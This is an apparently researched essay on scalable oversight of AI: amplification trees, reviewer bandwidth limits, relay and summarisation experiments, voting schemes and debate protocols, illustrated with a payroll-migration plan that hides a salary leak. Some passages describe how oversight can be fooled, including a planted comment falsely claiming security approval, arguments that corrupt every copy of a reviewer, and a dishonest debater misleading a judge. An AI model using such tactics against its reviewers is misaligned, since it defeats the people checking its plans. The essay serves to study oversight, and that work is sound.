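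Reviewers also pass false alarms up the tree. If 1% of the 10,000 readers at the bottom raise one, the people above have to dismiss about 100, and the more readily they dismiss alarms, the more real flaws they dismiss too.

Errors matter more when the answer to a question depends on every part. For example, one wrong subtotal makes the total of all salaries wrong. If each of the 11,111 people makes a mistake 1% of the time, at least one of them will almost certainly make one. In the toy experiments, accuracy was slightly lower at each additional level because every answer required several correct answers from the level below.

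Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*: several copies answer the same question and the group combines their answers. If three copies each err 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

In the payroll tree, with 15 minutes per copy, voting on every question would have these effects:

| Copies per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong answer among 11,111 | Total time |
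|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | almost 100% | 2,778 hours |
| 3 | 0.03% | 96% | 8,333 hours |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 13,889 hours |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.4% | 19,444 hours |

Doing seven times the work makes the tree reliable if the errors are independent. Shared blind spots limit voting just as they limit adding reviewers. If all copies make the same mistake on 0.8% of the questions, the tree will give at least about 89 wrong answers, however many votes are taken. HCH is especially vulnerable to this because it consists of copies of one person, who share her consistent mistakes.

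Majority voting also requires that correct answers can match. Two people proposing the next step of a plan may both be right and still disagree, unlike two people adding up the same column of numbers. Christiano suggests that three copies talk, each propose an action, and then each approve any proposals they consider good. The group picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals. If one copy is bad, the other two have to recognise good proposals more often than chance. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random and can't tell them apart, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

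Sequences of actions make this harder. Three copies may have three sensible plans in mind, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, only the copy who thought of it may know how to continue. Christiano says the copies must agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. Agreeing takes time, which leaves each copy less time to think about the actions themselves.

The copies also need to be about equally capable, because a bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could persuade them to accept its proposal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies chains of overseers supervising more capable systems. It measures capability in Elo points, as in chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system is 400 points stronger than the baseline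 overseer, and less often for even stronger systems.

### How much one reviewer may read

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A tree of 1.1 billion person-days would then contain about 1,100 copies of him with that urge. If reliability amplification reduced the rate to one day in a billion, the tree would contain about one.

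It wouldn't help against a message that affects every copy the same way. Christiano calls such a message an *attack*. His example is a clever argument for sabotaging the group, which would turn ten copies of him into ten saboteurs if they all read it. *Security amplification* means organising people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano would do this by restricting what each person reads.

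In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the alignment researcher William Saunders calls a person without this restriction a *high-bandwidth overseer*. She can receive any text and has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of it as she can. A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only messages from a small fixed set and passes on everything else by pointer, so somebody could record her response to every message in the set and replace her with the resulting table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a task could be accomplished by looking up responses in such a table many times should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could accomplish it.

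Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ messages contained no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming this of 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between attacks would appear. People could test about 10⁸ messages. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces roughly 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that people who try to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who choose queries at random. At 100 times, the ten people's year of work would equal testing 200 million random queries. He would be surprised if this turned up an attack on a careful overseer.

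Saunders translated the range into phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Two words allow 10,000² = 10⁸ combinations, and seven allow 10²⁸. Typical English is more predictable than arbitrary words, so he puts the same range at 10 to 38 words of ordinary text.

Whether large questions can always shrink this far is uncertain. Christiano's tentative argument uses µ(Q), the probability that he would produce the question Q if somebody asked him for one at random. He defines its complexity as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so questions he is unlikely to think of are more complex. Half the time, he would choose a random larger question and then pick one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ therefore has a probability of at least

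µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the Qᵢ are all the larger questions that could lead to it. If none of them accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability, Q′ is no more complex than the question it came from.

The question "When did this happen?" passes easily, because it could come from questions about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, and many other topics. With 16 subquestions per question, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its origin, since 2 × 16 = 2⁵. The hope is that repeated division makes every question simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition of complexity and expects that someone will find a better one.

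Reading so little also prevents the judge from using her *tacit knowledge*, the skills she has but can't explain. Translators from French, for example, rely partly on intuition and need to see the whole sentence. If each sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse, and if the work is divided enough, the group may know no French at all and can only suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if the group can still learn to make good use of outside information, including human experts.

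In the payroll plan, a reviewer who reads a whole page may sense that something is wrong before she can say what, perhaps because a backup runs at a strange hour. She loses this ability if she only sees questions such as "Does this command make a folder public?" But a full page also gives the planner a way to influence her. The planner might add a comment beside step 40,000 claiming that the security team has already approved every later step. If she believes the comment and repeats it in her report, the people above her may stop checking as well. Saunders warns that corruption can spread this way from one copy to others, and that it has more chances to start in a larger tree.

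Saunders also warns against counting evidence for one kind of overseer, high-bandwidth or low-bandwidth, as evidence for the other. People find the high-bandwidth version plausible because they can imagine themselves reading and delegating, whereas Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version more likely to work. Saunders thinks the low-bandwidth version couldn't draw on people's ordinary judgement, so its designers would first have to state explicitly how to reason. Realising this made him more nervous about the whole approach.

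Small questions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Christiano and Saunders both give the example of asking what the user wants and then asking which action is best according to those wishes. The group ends up searching for the action that scores highest on a description of the user's wishes, and that description may be wrong. The people in the tree have to know to avoid this division, and they wouldn't learn that from a vote or a limit on reading.

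### A day is short, and large organisations fail too

The reader who had asked about ten levels pointed out that one day isn't even enough time to become fluent in calculus. He asked how Christiano imagined a typical day at each level, and got no reply in that discussion.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a critique on MIRI's website. He imagined people who start with arithmetic, work for one day, and understand algebra by the end. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires really understanding calculus. Ought notes that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, because each person can perform one step of a simple computer. But the people would then be running a program that none of them understood, and their good intentions would not affect what it did.

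Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following written rules. For the same reason, a tree of reviewers could approve a bad plan even if every reviewer were honest.

In replies that appear alongside the critique, Christiano said he aimed to start with weak agents that aren't searching for harmful solutions, and to combine them only in ways that add ability without starting such a search. He didn't claim that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning, and he agreed that if the group did start such a search, "we're back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about how well thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

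Giving each person more time would help with learning, but it would make the training data more expensive. As Yudkowsky understood the proposal, people were limited to a day because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. At that rate, 24,000 examples would take 2,000 person-years.

A reviewer needs to learn less than whoever devised the payroll plan, since she only has to recognise whether it is acceptable. One day may be plenty for checking how the plan copies records. If the plan depends on tax rules that take months to learn, we would need evidence that thousands of beginners can replace one tax lawyer. The tree could instead consist of copies of a tax lawyer, but they would have the same difficulty with other subjects they didn't know.

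The comparison with large organisations is less abstract, because people have seen large organisations fail. Christiano and colleagues argue that a group of model copies has several advantages over a human organisation. The copies only have to do better together than one would alone, so if ten of them achieve a 10% improvement, the model can learn from it. They can work in sequence on tasks that people can't do in parallel. They also have no careers or conflicting interests to manage. Even human organisations, despite their problems, often do much better than individuals.

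One critic with experience of several bureaucracies replied that they work badly because good ways of dividing a problem are rare and hard to find, more than because people are selfish. In the critic's view, most people in them mean well, but instructions from above never cover every case, so people lower down have to guess. Even organisations that exist to inform one decision-maker, such as intelligence services, work badly. The critic added that it is hard to tell who has done good work without knowing the subject, and that anyone who delegates that judgement still has to decide whom to trust with it.

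A defender of HCH answered that the tree could be extremely wasteful. The person at the top could send her whole question to many independent teams, and the tree could spend more than 99% of its time on criticism and checking. The critic thought this would help only if the person already knew what to check, because she can't notice that the tree has overlooked a question she doesn't know exists. The defender wasn't convinced, but conceded that the case was harder to make for iterated amplification, which doesn't have the resources for such elaborate arrangements.

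In the payroll example, the person at the top might ask only whether every record arrives intact. All 11,111 people could then answer correctly, and the salary file could still become public. She could also ask what else to check, but a reviewer would still have to think of temporary folders within their 15 minutes.

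## Experiments that split long tasks among people or models

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how well people can divide up their thinking, and in 2018 researchers began to test it. From September to November that year, Ben Goldhaber, working with Ought, ran a relay with 103 volunteer programmers. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that poses problems requiring both mathematics and programming and checks the answers automatically. Goldhaber and Evans estimate in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

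The players started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four. One person working at the estimated solo speed would have needed between 13 and 60 hours to solve all 40. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers were spread across so many puzzles that only 25 got more than five players. Some of the unsolved puzzles might have been solved with more turns, including one where the answer was off by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and Evans had no matched group of solo programmers, and their players had no practice at working in relay, so they conclude only that a relay of beginners is probably less efficient than one person.

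One player described sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug was harder, because it often meant understanding both the puzzle and the program. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle, and the program still had one wrong line at the end, which mishandled the first digit of each number.

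Ten minutes per person may be too short. Another researcher, who had predicted before the relay began that it would go badly, thought 30 minutes each would have worked much better, even on somewhat harder problems. If catching up takes eight minutes, a player with ten minutes has two left to work, and a player with 30 has 22. Tripling the time per person would therefore give eleven times as much useful working time, while tripling the number of people would give three times as much.

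### Judging an argument from a few quotations

Ought next tried dividing a judgement. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. Either way, the expert then built the best argument for the claim, using subclaims to support it and quotations from the review to support each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

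The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. For a subclaim, that meant up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. For the main claim, it meant up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal. The judges estimated how likely the step was to hold, and the group accepted the claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, with two simpler versions of each argument for comparison:

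| What the judges had | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 2 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 69% |

(The first two rows include two arguments that the main analysis leaves out.)

The low rate of accepted false claims, one in 25, depends on pass marks that Ought chose after seeing the data. It deliberately favoured settings that let few false claims through. In the bottom row, a step passed only if roughly its most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. A more ordinary pass mark would have led to 21 errors in 49 claims from the same judgements, with nine false claims accepted and 12 true ones rejected. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also couldn't show that adding subclaims improved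 on quotations alone.

Requiring every step to pass rejects more good arguments as arguments get longer. These arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims passed. If each step of a true claim had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be about 81%, and an equally good 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time. A pass mark strict enough to stop bad plans could therefore reject nearly every good long plan, unless judgements on single steps became much more reliable.

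Some of the mistakes came from careless claims and badly built arguments, which better quality control might prevent, but others came from dividing the text. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The claim seemed plausible because, in the quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "slumming brats". He meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell, partly because one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered, and no 200-character quotation contained enough of them to show that the claim was false.

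Another false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. He was glad the film had spread, but his reason was its artistic treatment of history. Every subclaim sounded relevant, but none supported the point about politics. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

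Splitting the task also made true claims harder to establish. A reviewer can make a film sound excellent over a whole paragraph without ever saying so, and then no short quotation will convince a judge who sees nothing else.

### Rating a summary without reading the book

OpenAI applied the same idea to much longer texts, with AI models doing most of the reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, with earlier summaries as context. It then summarised these summaries in groups of typically 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

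People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two of its summaries. They judged a summary only against the text the model had received for that task. Higher up the tree, this text consisted of other summaries, so a rater could prefer a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake in them. But nobody had to read the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much for each example or comparison.

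For the final test, Wu and colleagues paid people to read whole books. They took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen, and assigned two readers to each. The readers wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and often read like a list of events.

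Whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than summaries from any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues expected this, since mistakes at each level carry over to the next. Ratings of the parts therefore overstated the quality of the whole, and only people who had read the books could measure by how much. More training on the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

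Some errors came directly from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and described a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about mystery novels, in which a detail may become important only hundreds of pages later, and about love or resentment that builds slowly. The signs of such a feeling may each be too small to include in a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book.

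The technical reason for splitting up novels has since largely disappeared, because by 2024 several commercial models could take in an entire novel at once. They no longer have to interpret a passage without the rest of the book. But a person rating the summary still has to read the book or trust someone else's account of it. The tree of summaries let that person trace a single fact from the final summary down through the levels to the original passage. A model that summarises the book in one go doesn't automatically provide a way to do this.

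### A million steps by vote

Earlier work split long tasks to help people judge them, while more recent work splits them to get them done correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

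Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that makes a separate request to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the resulting arrangement. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move. An undisputed step takes *k* votes and a disputed one takes more, whereas a fixed majority vote, as used in reliability amplification, takes the same number of votes on every question.

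Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This only helps if *p* is above one half. For a model that is right 99% of the time, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. The formula then gives these figures for a 90% chance of finishing without a single error:

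| Steps | Required lead | Expected votes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | about 2,040 |
| 100,000 | 3 | about 306,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 4 | about 40.8 million |

If the task is a hundred times longer, the winning answer at each step needs to lead by only one more vote. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. Without voting, the same model would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts.

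Each vote has to cover a very small piece of the task. If each request covered 1,000 moves, two correct answers would still match, but almost no answers would be correct, and by the same formulas the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much. Short, exact answers are cheap to repeat and easy to compare, which is an advantage of dividing work that the human experiments didn't have.

MAKER accepted an answer once it led by three votes, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This method relied on separate attempts going wrong at different steps. In a preliminary test, the model attempted 10,000 steps twice and got no step wrong both times. In the full task, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding badly formatted answers and any longer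 than 750 tokens, since both suggest faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

A reviewer of the payroll plan can't simply copy this method, even though the plan is ten times shorter. Meyerson and colleagues gave every model call the correct strategy, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. They could also calculate the right move for every step in advance, so they could measure *p* on a sample before choosing *k*. And they only had to check whether answers matched exactly. For judgements in ordinary language, they suggest having another model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can make mistakes too.

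Above all, the arrangement of the disks contains everything about the past that matters for the next move. Nobody knows in advance what the equivalent is for the payroll plan. If reviewers see step 12,000 by itself, they will probably agree that copying the salary file to a temporary folder is fine, and a hundred more votes will only make that wrong verdict more certain. At step 71,000, reviewers would vote differently if they also had a current list of where the salary data was and who could open it, because they would see that the folder the step would make public contained salaries. But someone would have to think of keeping that list, and the next harmful combination might involve something that isn't on it.

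### Whether real problems divide

Wentworth thinks the relay failed because people rarely find good ways to divide intellectual work, a problem he thinks anyone who has worked in a company should have expected. His explanation matches the objection to HCH from experience of bureaucracies. Companies still struggle to divide such work, although they could earn a great deal by getting better at it. He accepts that some work divides well, as on assembly lines and in markets for interchangeable products. But he objects to relying on division for everything, because a large problem contains many smaller ones, and a single one that won't divide can spoil the result. He also warned that he was being deliberately one-sided.

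One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. An engineer who had worked on many teams of about ten people agreed. The members constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm, and only someone who understood both would notice. The engineer was sure that the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

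Wentworth also heard from a relay participant that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that progress usually came when one person ignored them and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. If that was typical, some of the four successes didn't come from dividing the work. But Goldhaber and Evans describe one puzzle on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

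The results fit Wentworth's argument fairly well. In the relay, players had ten minutes to work out for themselves how to divide the task, and they mostly failed. OpenAI could divide a book with a fixed program because summarising a chapter is much like summarising a page. Meyerson and colleagues decided beforehand what counted as a step, and they regard finding good divisions automatically as an open problem. Their success shows how far a task can scale once somebody has divided it well, but it isn't evidence that models can divide an unfamiliar task.

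Defenders of division replied that copies of one AI model have advantages that strangers in a relay lack. The copies can put a lot of effort once into developing a good way of working together and then reuse it everywhere, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth found this the most convincing reply, but thought people should test it if so much depends on it. The relay didn't test it, because its players had little chance to develop a method.

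A reviewer already has a finished plan, so she only has to divide the work of checking it. Helpers could compare 100,000 payroll records with their copies while she spends her forty hours on questions that require understanding the whole migration. But she has to recognise which questions those are. An AI helper that reads the whole plan could suggest some, but the experiments here don't measure how many it would miss.

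### Flaws that no single part shows

In the film reviews and the novels, some passages seemed clear on their own but meant something different in context. Steps in a plan can mislead a reviewer in the same way. For example, a command to delete a folder called "old" looks like tidying up unless the reviewer knows that an earlier step put the only complete set of records there.

Missing steps are even harder to find. If the payroll plan never makes a backup, each of its 100,000 steps may still be correct, and a reviewer who sees only one of them has no reason to object. Someone has to start from a list of what a good migration should contain and search the plan for each item, just as the judges of the claim about China needed to ask what evidence should have been there.

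Small signs, such as those of slowly building resentment in a novel, get lost when each reviewer reports only what seems important. Suppose a plan rounds every salary payment down by less than a cent. If 10,000 reviewers each see one payment, each may reasonably ignore the difference. Adding up the differences would reveal the pattern, but only if each reviewer reported the amount instead of dismissing it as too small to matter.

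A mistake in the shared instructions can go undetected no matter how many votes are taken. If Meyerson and colleagues had supplied a wrong strategy, models that followed it would have agreed on the wrong moves. Similarly, a thousand reviewers using last year's tax table would approve the same wrong deductions, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the plan was sound.

Ought proposed a partial remedy for such failures. A worker could call up the entire tree of questions and answers, including the questions above her own, and ask helpers to look for problems in it. But the tree would be too large for anyone to read, so the helpers would have to divide it among themselves. Ought recognised that this was circular, because the group might be able to repair its mistakes if it could reason well about such a large tree, but it may not be able to reason that well until it has repaired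 them.

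## A debate that sends the judge to one disputed step

Ought's remedy was circular because someone had to find the faults in a tree too large to read. Debate gives that job to an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person, who decides which one gave her the most useful true information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge settles whatever point they still disagree about at the end, without having to search for errors herself.

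Both debaters see the question, and each chooses an answer to state. They may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the winner.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence would be a poor signal to stop. After Bob's first statement, she might have been sure of Bali because she hadn't thought about her passport, and after Alice's reply, she might have been sure of Alaska.

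A full comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and every other destination, but the debate follows only one line of argument. If Alice drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer. Irving and colleagues argue that the line two strong opponents choose is evidence about all the lines they didn't take. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves in Go can still guess which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins. The argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers say has to be tested in each setting.

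In the payroll example, Bob can read all 100,000 steps and show the judge the two that together leak the salary file. Reading this pair takes her two minutes, whereas checking every pair would take more than 41,000 years. She reads only 0.002% of the steps herself, so the verdict depends on whether Bob finds the flaw and whether she recognises it.

### Halving the disagreement

To work out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast computer program that never makes a mistake, and assumed that both debaters argue perfectly. On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two debaters, the judge can answer every question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems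 that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though the time needed may double with every extra digit.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. If her two answers add up to 169, at least one must be wrong. Suppose she says 95 below 500, which is correct, and 74 above, where there are really 73. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after at most ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 511, which she has to call prime. The judge finds that 511 is 7 × 73, and Alice loses. The judge only has to add a few numbers and test whether one number is prime. For the primes below a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds.

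The debaters can halve a sequence of actions in the same way. Alice describes the state of the payroll system after 50,000 steps and after 100,000. Bob says which half contains a false claim, and Alice describes the state in the middle of that half. They repeat this, and after 17 rounds they disagree about the effect of a single step.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. For the debate to work, Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes below 1,000 himself, but if the range were too large for any computer to count its primes, Alice could still make up a number, and Bob couldn't tell which half to dispute.

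Halving also fails when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the plan depends on 20 suppliers, each with an even chance of replying on time. Alice could describe a future in which all 20 do. Each reply is plausible, so Bob can't call any step false, but the chance that all 20 arrive on time is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### One debate per action

Irving and colleagues say that an agent working in the world needs one debate per action, because it can't choose an action until it has taken the previous one. At ten minutes each, 100,000 debates would take the judge 16,667 hours, ten times as long as reading every step once at one minute per step.

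They suggest training a model to predict her verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This saves her time, but the model can make mistakes, as the one that predicted Hugh's ratings did. The agent needs debates only during training. Afterwards it can act without one, because it has learned to choose actions it could defend.

Bob's job is harder when he can only argue about the next action, because when the agent copies the salary file, it hasn't yet chosen the step that will make the folder public. If the debate is about a complete plan or a finished trace, he can point to both steps. Irving and colleagues allow for this, since a debater may submit a long document as its answer and reveal only small parts of it to the judge.

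### One gate in a billion

In the halving procedure, the judge has to read a description of the whole system in every round, which for the payroll plan might include every employee's record. *Cross-examination*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020, avoids this. Alice writes down every intermediate result of her computation. Bob then points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't change her results to suit Bob's challenge, because she has already committed to all of them.

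Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits (0s or 1s) and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. Everyone in the debate knows how the gates connect.

Suppose Alice writes down a value for every gate and her final answer is wrong. The first gate with a false value, in the order the circuit calculates them, has two correct inputs. Its value can't follow from those inputs, so Bob can point to that gate. If Alice has told the truth, every gate passes the check, so Bob can't make her lose by pointing to one.

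The judge first reads the number of the gate Bob has chosen. Naming one of *m* gates takes log₂ *m* bits, because each bit halves the possibilities. She then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. In total she reads at most

log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits to name one gate | Total bits read |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 million | 20 | 23 |
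| 1 billion | 30 | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 43 |

(The middle column rounds up to whole bits.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read. Their main theorem is that the questions in PSPACE/poly are exactly those for which this number grows no faster than a constant times log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by allowing the judge a reference table of manageable size, prepared in advance for each length of question.

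To prove one half of this, they apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, which the judge might need a long computation to decide. Alice then writes out that computation gate by gate, and Bob points to one alleged error. The number of gates grows as a power of *n*, so Bob can identify one using a number of bits proportional to log *n*. To prove the other half, they show that a judge who reads so few bits follows a set of rules short enough to fit in the reference table.

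They conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit question, but that figure leaves out the constant. The formula still gives only 43 bits if the judge's computation takes *n*² gates, and 63 if it takes *n*³.

No other debate could do much better. Suppose the judge reads two bits and uses the first to choose the second. The second could be in either of two places, so there are three places she might look. If she reads *ℓ* bits this way, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 such places. If each of the *n* bits in the question can change the answer, all of them must be among those places, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*, which is 20 for a million bits. Choosing at random where to look hardly helps, because a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or 17 for a million.

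These figures are far better than those for random sampling, where a week of reading had a 2% chance of catching a single flaw. But the judge needs to read so little only because Bob checks everything, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Debaters with limits and people who disagree

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already removed that assumption for some questions. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computation than either debater.

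The computation can also depend on human opinion. It is treated as a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which require a judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. Each such instruction involves putting a question to a *human-judgement oracle*, which returns yes or no. In theory, the oracle answers questions without revealing how it works. In practice, the debaters use what they learned in training to predict people's answers, and only the judge's questions go to real people. Human time is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

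If people always give the same answer to the same question, cross-examination works as before. Alice writes out everything she did, Bob names one step, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to a person, however long Alice's record is.

Different people often give different answers, though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a researcher who has an AI system combine the results of existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them agree that it has such a flaw.

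The protocol also stops Alice from choosing how uncertain steps turn out, as she did with the 20 suppliers. For each such step, she states the probability of a yes, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The outcome is a yes if what is left is below Alice's stated probability. For example, if Alice gives 0.45 and Bob gives 0.80, 0.25 is left, so a step with a stated probability of 0.7 gets a yes. As long as one of them picks at random, neither can control the result.

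In a single run of this protocol, an honest Alice has at least a 60% chance of winning, and if the right answer is no, a dishonest Alice has at most a 40% chance. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of a mistake as small as needed. Reaching 99% reliability would take about 130 independent repetitions.

The number of human answers the judge needs depends on how sensitive the final result is to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of a yes changes by at most *δ* on every question to the oracle, the probability of a final yes must change by less than *Kδ*. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

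A rule that requires approval of every step fails this condition badly. Suppose the payroll plan passes only if people approve all 100,000 steps. The plan always passes if they are certain to approve each step, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each with a probability of 99.999%. A change of 0.001 percentage points per answer moves the result by 63 points, so *K* is at least 63,000. The method saves human effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 316 here.

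A rule that picks one step at random and accepts the plan if people approve that step has a *K* of about 1, but it would almost always accept a plan with a single fatal step. The guarantee for noisy answers therefore works best when no single judgement can decide the result. If one step can be fatal, the guarantee is of little use unless people recognise that step consistently.

The number of answers the judge needs is constant, but it can be large. Even with *K* equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol must collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because she may have to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate. At a minute per answer, this would take about 166 working years. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also written a version whose proof a computer can check. It uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those.

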